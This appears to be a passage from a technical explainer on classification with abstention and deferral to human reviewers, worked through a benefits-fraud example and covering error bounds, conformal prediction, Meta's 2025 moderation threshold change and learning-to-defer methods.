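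The three settings can give different results when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the number of claims in group D doubles to 1,000 while the other groups stay the same. With a fixed penalty of 0.25 per abstention, the system still makes 360 errors, but reviewers have to handle 1,400 claims instead of 900. With a fixed budget of 900 reviews, group D alone exceeds the budget, so the system has to decide 100 claims in D and all of E. Its errors rise from 360 to 520, and claimants bear the effects.

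The three versions also require different things of the scores. With a fixed budget, the scores only have to rank cases correctly by their probability of error. An error target also requires enough labelled cases to find the threshold. With a fixed exchange rate, the scores must show whether each case's probability of error is above or below *t*, but not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this observation, training one classifier to predict whether the probability of a positive is above 1 − *t* and another to predict whether it is above *t*. The system answers "positive" if both classifiers place the probability above their thresholds, answers "negative" if both place it below, and abstains if it lies between the two.

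### Targets below the best full-coverage error rate

The agency's full-coverage error rate of 6.8% is the lowest its scores allow, a minimum known as the Bayes error rate. To reduce errors further, a designer has to gather more information or let the system abstain. In *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) ask how much a system must abstain to reach a target error rate below the Bayes error rate.

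They show that the lowest achievable selective error rate never rises as the abstention rate increases, and that it changes without jumps. Every reachable target therefore has a smallest abstention rate that achieves it. For every target above zero to be reachable, though, there must be cases on which the system's chance of error is arbitrarily close to zero. The agency's system gets even its safest claims, those in group A, wrong 1% of the time, so it cannot get below a selective error rate of 1% unless it stops deciding claims altogether.

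When the classes are fairly well separated, abstaining on a small share of cases can greatly reduce the error rate. Ndaoud and colleagues study two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same width. For example, if the centres of two equally common classes are about 4.6 standard deviations apart, the best classifier is wrong on 1% of cases when it decides them all. Abstaining on about 6% of cases cuts the selective error rate to about 0.1%. A classifier that decides every case could reach 0.1% only if the centres were about 6.2 standard deviations apart.

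More generally, the necessary abstention rate shrinks towards zero as the target becomes stricter, provided that the distance between the centres stays at a fixed fraction, greater than half, of the distance that the target would require without abstention. This result depends on bell curves, where doubtful cases quickly become rare as the classes move apart. Data with many wrong labels or ambiguous cases will require more abstentions.

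Ndaoud and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the threshold. Using labelled cases held out from training, it starts with the fewest abstentions and raises the abstention rate until the measured selective error rate meets the target. They describe this as a heuristic without a guarantee for a finite sample. Because the procedure tries many thresholds on the same labels, the one it picks may have met the target partly by luck, so an agency that uses it should measure the error rate again on fresh cases. Even then, if the true error rate is 3%, a sample of 500 decided claims would typically give a measured rate between 1.5% and 4.5%.

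### When the scores are wrong

Everything so far assumes the agency knows each claim's probability of error. In practice it has only estimates, and these can be wrong in two ways that cause different problems.

The scores may be miscalibrated but still rank the groups correctly. Suppose fraud spreads among ordinary-looking claims, so that 3% of group A's claims are fraudulent instead of 1%. The order of abstention stays the same, and if an abstention counts as 0.25 of an error, the agency is still right to abstain only on D and E. But the system now makes 480 errors, while the integral, which relies on the old scores, still gives 360. The rule depends only on the scores near the threshold, while the integral depends on every score below it. If an abstention counted as 0.02 of an error, the rule would fail too, because the agency would keep deciding group A's claims when it should abstain.

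Bad ranking is more harmful, because abstention can then raise the error rate among the remaining decisions. Suppose a new claim form makes honest people look suspicious, and only 10 of the 500 claims in D are fraudulent. If the system decides every claim, it makes 490 errors, a rate of 4.9%. If it abstains on D, it avoids 10 errors but gives up 490 correct decisions, leaving 480 errors in 9,500 decisions and a selective error rate of 5.1%.

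Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states exactly when this can happen. Suppose a system decides only cases with confidence of at least *b*. Lowering the cut-off to *a* adds the cases with confidence between *a* and *b*, so the new accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy above *b* and the accuracy in the added band. Raising the cut-off therefore never lowers selective accuracy if and only if no such band is more accurate than the cases above it. Doku calls this condition C2. Condition C1 requires that a case with higher confidence is never less likely to be right than a case with lower confidence. C1 guarantees C2, but C2 can hold without C1 because it compares averages, which can hide some cases in the wrong order.

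Neither condition requires calibrated scores. Doku calls the conditions straightforward and says they are mainly useful for checking, before deployment, whether accuracy on labelled cases rises from one confidence band to the next.

One set of hospital records passed this check. Doku used 10,000 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV database and trained a model to assign each one to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose through five bands of confidence, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. The model was right on 35% of all stays and on 86% of those with confidence of at least 0.6, but only 8% of stays reached that level. By the partition identity, the model would have been right on about 30% of the other 92%, so most of its correct answers were among those set aside. Abstaining below 0.6 raised accuracy on the remaining stays, as intended, but left nearly all the stays for people to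 handle.

Film ratings gave a different result. Doku trained a model on the earlier ratings in the MovieLens dataset and tested it on later ones. Doku measured confidence by the number of past ratings by the user or of the film, whichever was smaller. The table gives the typical size of the error in stars (the root-mean-square error) as the system set aside its least confident predictions. It also gives the error when predictions were set aside at random, and when the system set aside those on which five versions of the model disagreed most.

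| Predictions set aside | By number of past ratings | At random | By disagreement of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.023 | 1.028 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.024 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.034 | 1.025 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.001 |

Using the number of past ratings helped at first, but the error rose once the system set aside more than 10% of predictions. At 25%, the remaining predictions were worse than if the system had never abstained. Doku's explanation is that a count of past ratings measures how much data the model had, but not whether people's tastes have since changed. In a test on users with no history, where missing data was the main problem, the number of ratings for each film worked well as a measure of confidence. The error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the system set aside more predictions.

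The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The failure comes mainly from one way of splitting one dataset, and the error rises only 0.014 stars from its lowest point, although the random column varies by just 0.004. All of Doku's tests used stored data, so none shows how a working pipeline would have behaved.

The same experiments cast doubt on one of Doku's checks. Doku suggests testing C1 with a rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for none. But the correlation was higher on the later film ratings, where abstention failed (0.043), than in a test on films with no history, where abstention helped slightly (0.015). So a positive correlation is a poor guide to whether abstention will help, and the curve itself is a better one.

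Doku also tried to fix the failure by updating the thresholds on recent ratings, but this did not help. With 15% of predictions set aside, the average error was 1.032 with updated thresholds and 1.028 without them. New thresholds change how many cases the system sets aside, but they cannot correct a bad ranking of cases. Measuring confidence by disagreement among the five models worked better, and the error fell at every step but one.

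A bad ranking can also come from a poor formula. On advertising data from the company Criteo, Doku first used hand-picked weights to sort sessions into three levels by confidence that the visitor would buy something. Purchases followed 9.3% of sessions in the lowest level but 6.9% in the middle one. A standard statistical model trained on the same information put the levels in the right order, with purchase rates of 4.8%, 7.6% and 14.5% from lowest to highest. Doku counts the inversion as a breach of C2, but two neighbouring levels in the wrong order breach only C1. To breach C2, the lowest level would also need a higher purchase rate than the middle and highest levels combined. Levels in the wrong order are therefore a reason to look at the whole curve, but they do not by themselves prove that abstaining does harm.

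## Limiting false positives and false negatives separately

Chow's rule treats a missed fraud and a false accusation as equally harmful, and so does any limit on the overall error rate. Suppose the benefits agency has to decide every claim and keep its overall error rate at or below 8.5%. Three very different thresholds meet this limit:

| Threshold | Groups marked fraudulent | False positives | False negatives | Overall error rate | Honest claimants accused | Frauds missed |
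|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | D, E, F | 440 | 340 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 34% |
| 0.5 | E, F | 140 | 540 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 54% |
| 0.8 | F | 20 | 820 | 8.4% | 0.2% | 82% |

The agency could move from the first threshold to the last, miss more than twice as many frauds, and still stay within its limit. The last two columns would show the change, since they give the false positive rate (the share of honest claims marked as fraudulent) and the false negative rate (the share of fraudulent claims cleared).

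Abstention can lower the selective error rate while raising the error rate on the frauds the system decides. When the system abstains on groups D and E, its selective error rate falls from 6.8% to 4.0%. But it now decides only 520 of the 1,000 frauds and clears 340 of those, so it is wrong on 65% of the frauds it decides, up from 54%, because most of the frauds it used to catch were in group E. As a share of all 1,000 frauds, its misses fall from 54% to 34%. Both figures are correct, so a limit on "the false negative rate" has to state its denominator. Below, the false positive and false negative rates are each shares of all cases in the relevant class, including those on which the system abstains.

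### Two thresholds with abstention between them

Chow's rule abstains on scores between *t* and 1 − *t*, so a single penalty for abstaining sets both thresholds. A system has to set the thresholds independently to control false positives and false negatives separately. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, showed how to do this using the values assigned to the possible outcomes.

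When scores are calibrated and correct decisions cost nothing, Chow's reasoning still applies, but each threshold depends on the cost of a different error:

lower threshold = cost of an abstention / cost of a false negative

upper threshold = 1 − cost of an abstention / cost of a false positive

If a missed fraud costs the agency 1,000 euros, a false accusation 250 and an abstention 100, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.60, and the system abstains on groups C and D. If false accusations become more costly, only the upper threshold moves. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, abstention is too expensive for any claim.

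Tortorella's full version also rewards correct decisions. It sets the thresholds using error rates measured on labelled cases, so the scores need not be calibrated. Tortorella tested it with seven sets of costs on the medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. Abstaining was worthwhile only under the three sets with the highest error costs.

Between the two settings with the highest error penalties, doubling the penalty for both errors raised the upper threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 and left the lower one at 0.10. The false positive rate fell from 12% to 4%, and the false negative rate stayed at 6%. However, the system identified 24% of diabetic women, down from 45%, and abstained on 70% of them, up from 49%. The test set contained fewer than 154 women, so these percentages are rough.

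### The lowest possible sum of the two error rates

How low can both error rates go at once? The answer depends on how much the scores of the two classes overlap:

| Group | Share of all frauds | Share of all honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | 66.0% |
| B | 10.0% | 21.1% |
| C | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| D | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| E | 28.0% | 1.3% |
| F | 18.0% | 0.2% |

The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is the largest difference, over all sets of scores, between the share of frauds whose scores fall in the set and the share of honest claims whose scores do. TV is 0 if the two classes have the same distribution of scores and 1 if their scores never overlap. In the running example, groups C to F give the largest difference. They contain 84.0% of frauds and 12.9% of honest claims, so TV is 0.711.

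A system that decides every claim marks some set of scores as fraudulent. The share of frauds it catches can exceed the share of honest claimants it accuses by at most TV. Since the false negative rate is one minus the share of frauds caught,

false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ 1 − TV

For the agency, the false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 0.289. The agency reaches this minimum by marking groups C to F as fraudulent, which gives a false positive rate of 0.129 and a false negative rate of 0.160. No threshold on these scores lets the agency accuse at most 5% of honest claimants and miss at most 6% of frauds, because those two limits add up to only 0.11.

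The bound holds at any base rate and for uncalibrated scores, but it is a minimum, and most thresholds give a higher sum. At a threshold of 0.5, the sum is 0.556. That threshold still produces the fewest total errors, 680, compared with 1,320 when C to F are marked. Minimizing the sum conflicts with minimizing total errors because the sum gives the error rate among 1,000 frauds the same weight as the error rate among 9,000 honest claims.

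### The same bound with abstention

We derive the extension to abstention from the bound above, not from a published source. Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the shares of honest and fraudulent claims, respectively, on which the system abstains.

Suppose the agency marked every abstained claim as fraudulent. The system would then decide every claim, so the bound would apply. The false negative rate would stay the same, and the false positive rate would rise by *a*₀:

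false positive rate + *a*₀ + false negative rate ≥ 1 − TV

Suppose instead that the agency cleared every abstained claim. Now the false negative rate would rise by *a*₁:

false positive rate + false negative rate + *a*₁ ≥ 1 − TV

Both inequalities hold for the same system, so the one with the smaller abstention rate gives the tighter bound:

false positive rate + false negative rate + min(*a*₀, *a*₁) ≥ 1 − TV

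Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025) use a similar technique in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* for a different problem, in which an adversary may have corrupted the data. In their proof, they count an abstention first as one answer and then as the other to find how fast errors can shrink as the sample grows.

The agency can compare marking groups C to F with abstaining on C and D:

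| | Marks C to F | Marks E and F, abstains on C and D |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.129 | 0.016 |
| False negative rate | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Smaller abstention rate (honest claims) | 0 | 0.113 |
| Sum | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Abstention lowers the false positive rate by 0.113, which is exactly the share of honest claimants on which the system now abstains. The sum leaves out the abstention rate among frauds, which is 0.38. The system would have caught these frauds without abstention, but catching them now depends on whoever handles the abstained claims.

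The sum can change. If the system also abstains on group B, the false negative rate drops to 0.060, but the abstention rate among honest claims rises to 0.324 and the sum rises to 0.400. The bound therefore limits what a designer can achieve, but it does not fix the sum for every design.

It also gives a quick way to check a vendor's promises. With limits of 5% and 6%, the system must abstain on at least 17.9% (0.289 − 0.11 = 0.179) of both honest and fraudulent claims. A vendor who promises fewer abstentions needs scores that separate the classes better.

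### The fewest abstentions under two error limits

These limits actually require the system to abstain on 29% of all claims, not 17.9%. To miss at most 6% of frauds, it can clear only group A. To accuse at most 5% of honest claimants, it can flag groups D, E and F as fraud, since they contain 4.9% of honest claimants. It has to abstain on the remaining groups, B and C.

When the score distributions are unknown, a designer has to learn such a rule from labelled cases. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) studies how well this can work. The method learns a region of plausible positives and a region of plausible negatives, each containing enough of its own class to meet that class's error limit. The system decides cases that fall in only one region and abstains where the regions overlap, so the aim is to minimize the overlap.

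Their guarantee has two parts, both of which hold with high probability. The error rate in each class exceeds its limit by at most a small slack. The abstention rate exceeds the lowest possible one, for the set of rules under consideration, by at most an amount of the order of

√(*d* · log *n* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of labelled cases and *d* measures how flexible the set of rules is. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as many labelled cases halve the excess. Kalan and colleagues also prove that no method can shrink it much faster in general.

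The slack for each class depends on how many labelled cases it has. With 1,000 labelled frauds and 9,000 honest claims, the slack for frauds is almost three times as large, so the guarantee is weaker for the rarer class. Some slack is unavoidable if the rule doesn't use randomness. In one constructed example, a rule can just meet both limits without ever abstaining, but every rule that stays strictly below both limits abstains on all cases.

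A randomised version removes the slack by expanding a class's region, with a small probability, to cover every case. This eliminates errors in that class but causes more abstentions. The limits then hold on average over the random draws, but an agency that draws once and keeps the result may still exceed them.

The method with this guarantee is hard to compute, so the experiments use neural networks trained on a smoother approximation of the problem. The table shows results on four datasets for the better of two such approximations and for a 2014 method by Lei. Both methods had a target error rate of 5% in each class, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

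| Data | Abstention rate, Lei's method | Abstention rate, new method | Error rates in the two classes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal measurements | 35.1% | 25.9% | 4.7% and 5.4% |
| Telescope signals | 59.7% | 43.3% | 4.2% and 4.9% |
| Vowel sounds | 56.1% | 44.8% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Motor currents | 28.3% | 1.7% | 4.4% and 5.4% |

The telescope result is the clearest, because the new method abstained much less often while keeping both average error rates under 5%. In the other three rows, the error rate for one class was slightly over its limit, which may account for a little of the improvement. The spinal data had only 93 test patients, and its abstention rates varied by about ten percentage points between runs. Even the better method abstained on more than 40% of the telescope signals and vowel sounds. Keeping both error rates low can require many abstentions when the classes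 overlap.

Limiting both error rates does not limit the share of accusations that are wrong. Under the agency's limits of 5% and 6%, the system marks 1,100 claims as fraudulent, and 440 of them are honest. The false positive rate is only 4.9%, but 40% of the accusations are wrong because honest claims are so much more common than frauds. An agency that wants a large majority of its accusations to be right needs a separate limit on the share that are wrong.

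### Conformal prediction and its error level

Conformal prediction can control errors without assuming anything about the shape of the data. The version that is most practical to run works as follows:

1. The agency picks an error level, such as 5%, and a measure of how strange a claim looks with a given label. One option is the distance to the most similar training claim with that label.
2. It calculates the strangeness of 99 other past claims with their true labels. These form the calibration set.
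3. When a new claim arrives, the system tries out the label "fraudulent". If 2 of the 99 calibration claims are at least as strange, the label gets a p-value of (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%.
4. The system drops any label with a p-value of 5% or less, so it drops "fraudulent".
5. It then tries "honest". If 40 calibration claims are at least as strange, the p-value is 41% and the label stays.

Only "honest" is left, so the system clears the claim. It would abstain if both labels or neither had survived.

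The guarantee depends on the new claim, with its true label, being equally likely to take any position among 100 claims ranked by strangeness. It then has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest and losing its true label. This requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the past and new claims is equally probable. Independent claims from an unchanging population satisfy this assumption, but it fails when fraudsters change their methods.

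The 5% is easy to misread. It is the share of all cases whose set of remaining labels lacks the true one, not the error rate among the decisions the system issues. An empty set always lacks the true label, and a set with both labels never does. As Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show, it follows that

chosen error level = share of empty sets + share of single-label sets × their error rate

At a level of 5%, 10,000 cases produce 500 errors on average. The error rate among accepted decisions depends on where these errors fall:

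| Empty sets | Single-label sets | Two-label sets | Wrong single-label sets | Error rate among accepted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 5% |
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

The system in the second row abstains two and a half times as often but has twice the error rate among the cases it decides. All 500 errors fall on those 5,000 cases, because a set with both labels always includes the correct one. A buyer who hears "5% error" therefore also needs to know how many sets of each size the system produced. Counting them doesn't require true labels, so an agency can use new claims to estimate the error rate among decided cases before anyone investigates the claims.

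The identity is exact only for an online version that learns the true label after every case and breaks ties at random. With a fixed calibration set, an unlucky sample can make the true error rate higher than the chosen level. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues correct for this by running the system at a stricter level, reduced by

√(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*h*))

where *h* is the size of the calibration set and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For 95% confidence, 5,000 calibration cases require a reduction of 1.7 percentage points, so the agency would run the system at 3.3% to guarantee 5%. With 500 cases, the reduction is 5.5 points, more than the whole 5%, and this formula cannot provide the guarantee at all. The correction allows for the worst case, and in practice the difference is usually smaller.

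Changing the error level also gives only partial control over abstention. A stricter level leaves more two-label sets, while a looser one eventually produces more empty sets. In one experiment by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues on whether chemicals biodegrade, no error level produced single-label sets for more than about 40% of cases, so the system had to abstain on the remaining 60% or more.

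The ordinary version, like any overall error limit, allows errors to concentrate in one class. All 500 errors in 10,000 claims could fall among the 1,000 frauds, so that half of the frauds lose their true label. A version called Mondrian conformal prediction prevents this by setting a separate error level for each class. It tests the label "fraudulent" by comparing the claim only with past frauds, and the label "honest" by comparing it only with past honest claims. With both levels at 5%, about 50 of the 1,000 frauds and 450 of the 9,000 honest claims lose their true label.

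These are the same class-wise error rates that Kalan and colleagues limit. The conformal guarantee works with any measure of strangeness, but a poor measure leads to many abstentions. The agency also cannot calculate the error rate among accepted frauds from new claims alone, because it does not know which of them are frauds. It has to estimate that rate from past claims with known labels.

### Meta's change to automated removals

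In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, chose to accept more false negatives (harmful posts left online) in its automated moderation to reduce false positives (allowed posts removed). It began to require more confidence before its systems removed a post. For less severe violations, it also relied more on users to report posts before the systems acted. A post stays visible while the system waits for a report, so abstaining has the same immediate effect as clearing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the change "a trade-off" that would "catch less bad stuff", according to Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*.

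According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

To track the opposite error, Meta uses prevalence, which Facebook (2019) defined as the share of all content views that are views of violating content. Meta estimates it by labelling a sample of viewed content. Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation in early 2025, but violent and graphic content on Facebook became more common:

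| Period | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automated detection |
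| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

The best evidence for a trade-off is that Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2025 directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, an admission it had little reason to invent. The later figures are much weaker evidence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed that quarter's increases largely to new training and procedures for the people who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards, which may also affect comparisons. Prevalence was about three times as high in mid-2026 as in late 2024, but it is unclear from the figures how much of the increase came from the higher thresholds.

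Better detection can reduce one type of error without increasing the other, which a higher threshold on the same scores cannot do. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. Over the same period, it reported no general worsening in mistaken removals.

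The latest report puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this as the share of removals that were correct, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The false positive rate would instead divide mistaken removals by all posts that follow the rules. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. If most content follows the rules, that figure is close to the false positive rate.

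The number of mistakes can fall without each removal becoming more reliable. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that this number depends on both precision and the number of removals. If 10% to 20% of removals were mistakes at the end of 2024 and about 9% were in 2026, better precision alone would have cut mistakes by roughly 10% to 55%. A reduction of more than 75% would also require fewer removals, and Meta did report fewer in many policy areas. The comparison is rough because the 75% applies to the United States and the precision figures are global.

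Prevalence is an equally imperfect substitute for the false negative rate. It rises when people post or view more violating content, even if the system catches the same share of it. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, it also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. To calculate a false negative rate, Meta would have to estimate the total number of violating posts, including those it removed, and the share it left online.

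## Choosing which cases to send to a person

Chow's rule selects the cases the system is most likely to get wrong. If a person then decides those cases, the agency also has to consider how often that person gets them wrong.

### The deferral rule

For a single claim, let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is wrong and *h* the probability that the reviewer's decision is wrong. Let *q* be the cost of the reviewer's time as a fraction of the cost of an error. The expected cost is *p* if the system decides and *h* + *q* if the reviewer does, so the agency should defer the claim when

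*h* + *q* < *p*

Choosing the cheaper option for each claim also gives the lowest total cost if the reviewer's accuracy on one claim does not depend on which other claims they receive. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves the rule for any number of classes when the reviewer's time is free. If the reviewer knows things that the system does not, for example from a phone call with the claimant, *h* is the reviewer's average error rate on claims that look the same to the system.

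Chow's rule is the special case in which *h* + *q* is the same for every claim. Suppose instead that the agency's reviewer catches 80% of frauds and clears 85% of honest claims in every group. On a claim with score *s*, the reviewer is wrong with probability 0.20*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*):

| Group | System's probability of error | Reviewer's probability of error | Errors removed per deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
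| A | 0.010 | 0.151 | −0.141 |
| B | 0.050 | 0.153 | −0.103 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| D | 0.400 | 0.170 | 0.230 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.115 |
| F | 0.100 | 0.195 | −0.095 |

If the agency only wants to minimize errors, it should defer C, D and E. If a review must prevent more than 0.04 errors on average to be worthwhile, the agency should leave C to the system.

Chow's rule would also pick C, D and E at a suitable threshold, but it can pick the wrong groups for a different reviewer. Suppose a more suspicious reviewer catches 95% of frauds but clears only 60% of honest claims. This reviewer is wrong on 33% of the claims in C, where the system is wrong on 20%, and on 8.5% of those in F, where the system is wrong on 10%. The agency should send this reviewer group F and let the system decide group C. Chow's rule cannot do that. The system is less certain about C than about F, so any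 threshold that sends F also sends C, and sending C would add 117 errors.

### A lower total with more false accusations

With the original reviewer, the agency gets these results as it defers more groups, starting with the group that gains most per review:

| Groups deferred | Reviews | False negatives | False positives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 540 | 140 | 680 |
| D | 500 | 380 | 185 | 565 |
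| D, E | 900 | 436 | 83 | 519 |
| C, D, E | 1,800 | 292 | 191 | 483 |
| C, D, E, F | 2,000 | 328 | 174 | 502 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 1,350 | 1,550 |

The reviewer alone would make more than twice as many errors as the system alone. Together they can still make 29% fewer errors than the system alone, because the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the claims in C, D and E.

Deferring D and E reduces both kinds of error. Deferring C as well lowers the total further, from 519 to 483, but raises false positives from 83 to 191, more than the 140 that the system produces without a reviewer. The system clears everyone in C, so any false positives there come from the reviewer. Of the 900 claims in C, the reviewer catches 144 frauds but accuses 108 honest people.

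The pipeline with the fewest total errors may therefore produce more errors of one kind. Whether the agency should accept that depends on how much harm each kind does. If a false accusation does more than 144/108, or about 1.33, times as much harm as a missed fraud, the agency should stop at D and E.

### Training a system to defer

In practice, the agency has to learn the reviewer's error rates from past claims. For each claim, it needs the information the system had, the true label and the reviewer's decision. A simple method is to train a classifier to predict the label and another model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, then let either the classifier or the reviewer decide, whichever is more likely to be right.

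Mozannar and Sontag instead train one model with deferral as an extra answer. For benefit claims, the options are "fraudulent", "honest" and "defer". On each training claim, the penalty is 1 for the wrong label and 0 for the right one. The penalty for deferring is 1 if the reviewer got that claim wrong and 0 otherwise. Learning to pick the option with the lowest expected penalty is a standard problem called cost-sensitive learning.

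A small change to a model usually leaves its number of errors unchanged, so a count of errors gives the training procedure no direction in which to improve. Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smooth loss. The model gives each option a positive share, with the shares adding up to 1, and the loss on each training case is

−log(share of the true label) − *v* · log(share of "defer")

where *v* is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. When the reviewer was wrong, the model can reduce its loss only by raising the share of the true label. When the reviewer was right, the true label and deferral compete. For unequal costs, the loss weights the logarithm for each option by how much cheaper that option is than the most expensive one.

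With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the shares settle at

share of a label = probability of the label / (1 + *r*)

share of "defer" = *r* / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the probability that the reviewer is right. The denominators are equal, so picking the largest share reproduces the deferral rule for free reviews. In group D, the shares are 0.22 for "fraudulent", 0.33 for "honest" and 0.45 for "defer", so the model defers. In group F, "fraudulent" gets 0.50 and "defer" 0.45, so the system decides.

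Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small photographs in ten classes, using labels from crowd workers to simulate an average annotator who was right on 95.2% of images. They had these labels for only 5,000 training images, so they used a model to predict whether the annotator would have been right on each of another 50,000. The pipeline was right on 96.3% of images, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models. The classifier decided about 52% of the images and was right on 99.2% of those. These figures imply that the simulated annotator was right on only about 93% of the deferred images, below the 95.2% average, so images that were hard for the classifier were somewhat harder for people too.

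### Classifiers that are worse on the cases they hand over

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can help when the classifier is too simple to do well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A classifier that can only draw a straight boundary may fit neither group if it learns from both, but it can do well on the second group if it ignores the expert's. In their 200 simulations of a similar setup, training the classifier only on cases the expert had got wrong raised the pipeline's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over separate training (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1).

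The drawback of joint training is that the classifier may learn little about the cases that will be handed over. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, note that its error rate on these cases may be high, and they offer an extra loss term that encourages it to learn every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that this drawback makes joint training unsuitable for real use. When too few reviewers are available, the system has to decide the cases it handles worst.

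Joint training also makes a reviewer look more useful than they are when an agency compares the reviewer's errors on deferred claims with the errors the system would have made. The system's classifier never properly learned those claims, so it is fairer to compare the reviewer with a separate classifier trained to decide every claim.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) develops methods that first train the classifier in the ordinary way, then learn when to defer in a second stage. Mao proves that minimising the second-stage loss limits how far the deferral rule falls short of the best one available. An agency can use such a method with a classifier it already has, and the classifier can still decide the cases it passes on.

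### Finding the best pair of rules

Finding the best classifier and deferral rule together can be very hard, even with simple models. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features. A linear deferral rule uses another flat boundary to separate the system's cases from the person's. Mozannar and colleagues study data for which some pair of linear rules makes no errors. They prove that, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss. Without deferral, an efficient method can always find an error-free linear classifier if one exists.

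The proof assumes a person who answers "negative" on every case. The pipeline then answers "positive" only for cases that lie on the system's side of one boundary and on the positive side of the other. Earlier work had shown that finding two boundaries that enclose the positives in this way is hard.

Hard problems of this kind can still be solvable at moderate size. For each training case, let *t* be 1 if the classifier is wrong, *r* be 1 if the pipeline defers and *w* be 1 if the person was wrong, with each being 0 otherwise. The number of errors on the case is

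(1 − *r*) · *t* + *r* · *w*

The data already give *w*, but standard solvers have difficulty with the product of the unknowns *r* and *t*. Because both are 0 or 1, Mozannar and colleagues can replace (1 − *r*) · *t* with max(0, *t* − *r*), which linear constraints can express. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can then find the pair with the fewest training errors. A limit on the share of cases deferred can be added as another constraint.

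In one test with 1,000 artificial training cases, the best possible pair would have been wrong on 7.5% of new cases. The exact method was wrong on 11.2%, a faster approximation by Mozannar and colleagues on 17.8%, and the best earlier method on 21.4%.

The advantage was much smaller on real data. Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on nine tasks with human labels, including hate speech, chest X-rays and noisy photographs. A baseline that deferred cases based only on the classifier's confidence was the most accurate on four of the nine and never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best method. A likely reason is that the people's accuracy varied too little from case to case to change the order of deferral much. An agency should check whether a trained deferral rule beats a simple threshold before paying to collect the extra data.

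### When errors have different costs

The deferral rule extends to unequal costs by comparing the cost of each option. In the earlier example, a missed fraud costs 1,000 euros, a false accusation 250 and a review 100. With the reviewer who catches 80% of frauds and clears 85% of honest claims, the expected costs in euros per claim are:

| Group | Clear | Mark as fraudulent | Send to reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
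| A | 10 | 248 | 139 |
| B | 50 | 238 | 146 |
| C | 200 | 200 | 170 |
| D | 400 | 150 | 203 |
| E | 700 | 75 | 251 |
| F | 900 | 25 | 284 |

The reviewer should now receive only group C. Group D gained most from review when errors had equal costs, but marking all its claims as fraudulent is now cheaper than reviewing them. If the agency kept its old threshold of 0.5, the system would clear group D's claims at a cost of 400 euros each, and review would seem to save almost 200 euros a claim. Lowering the threshold so that the system marks these claims as fraudulent would save 250 euros a claim without a reviewer.

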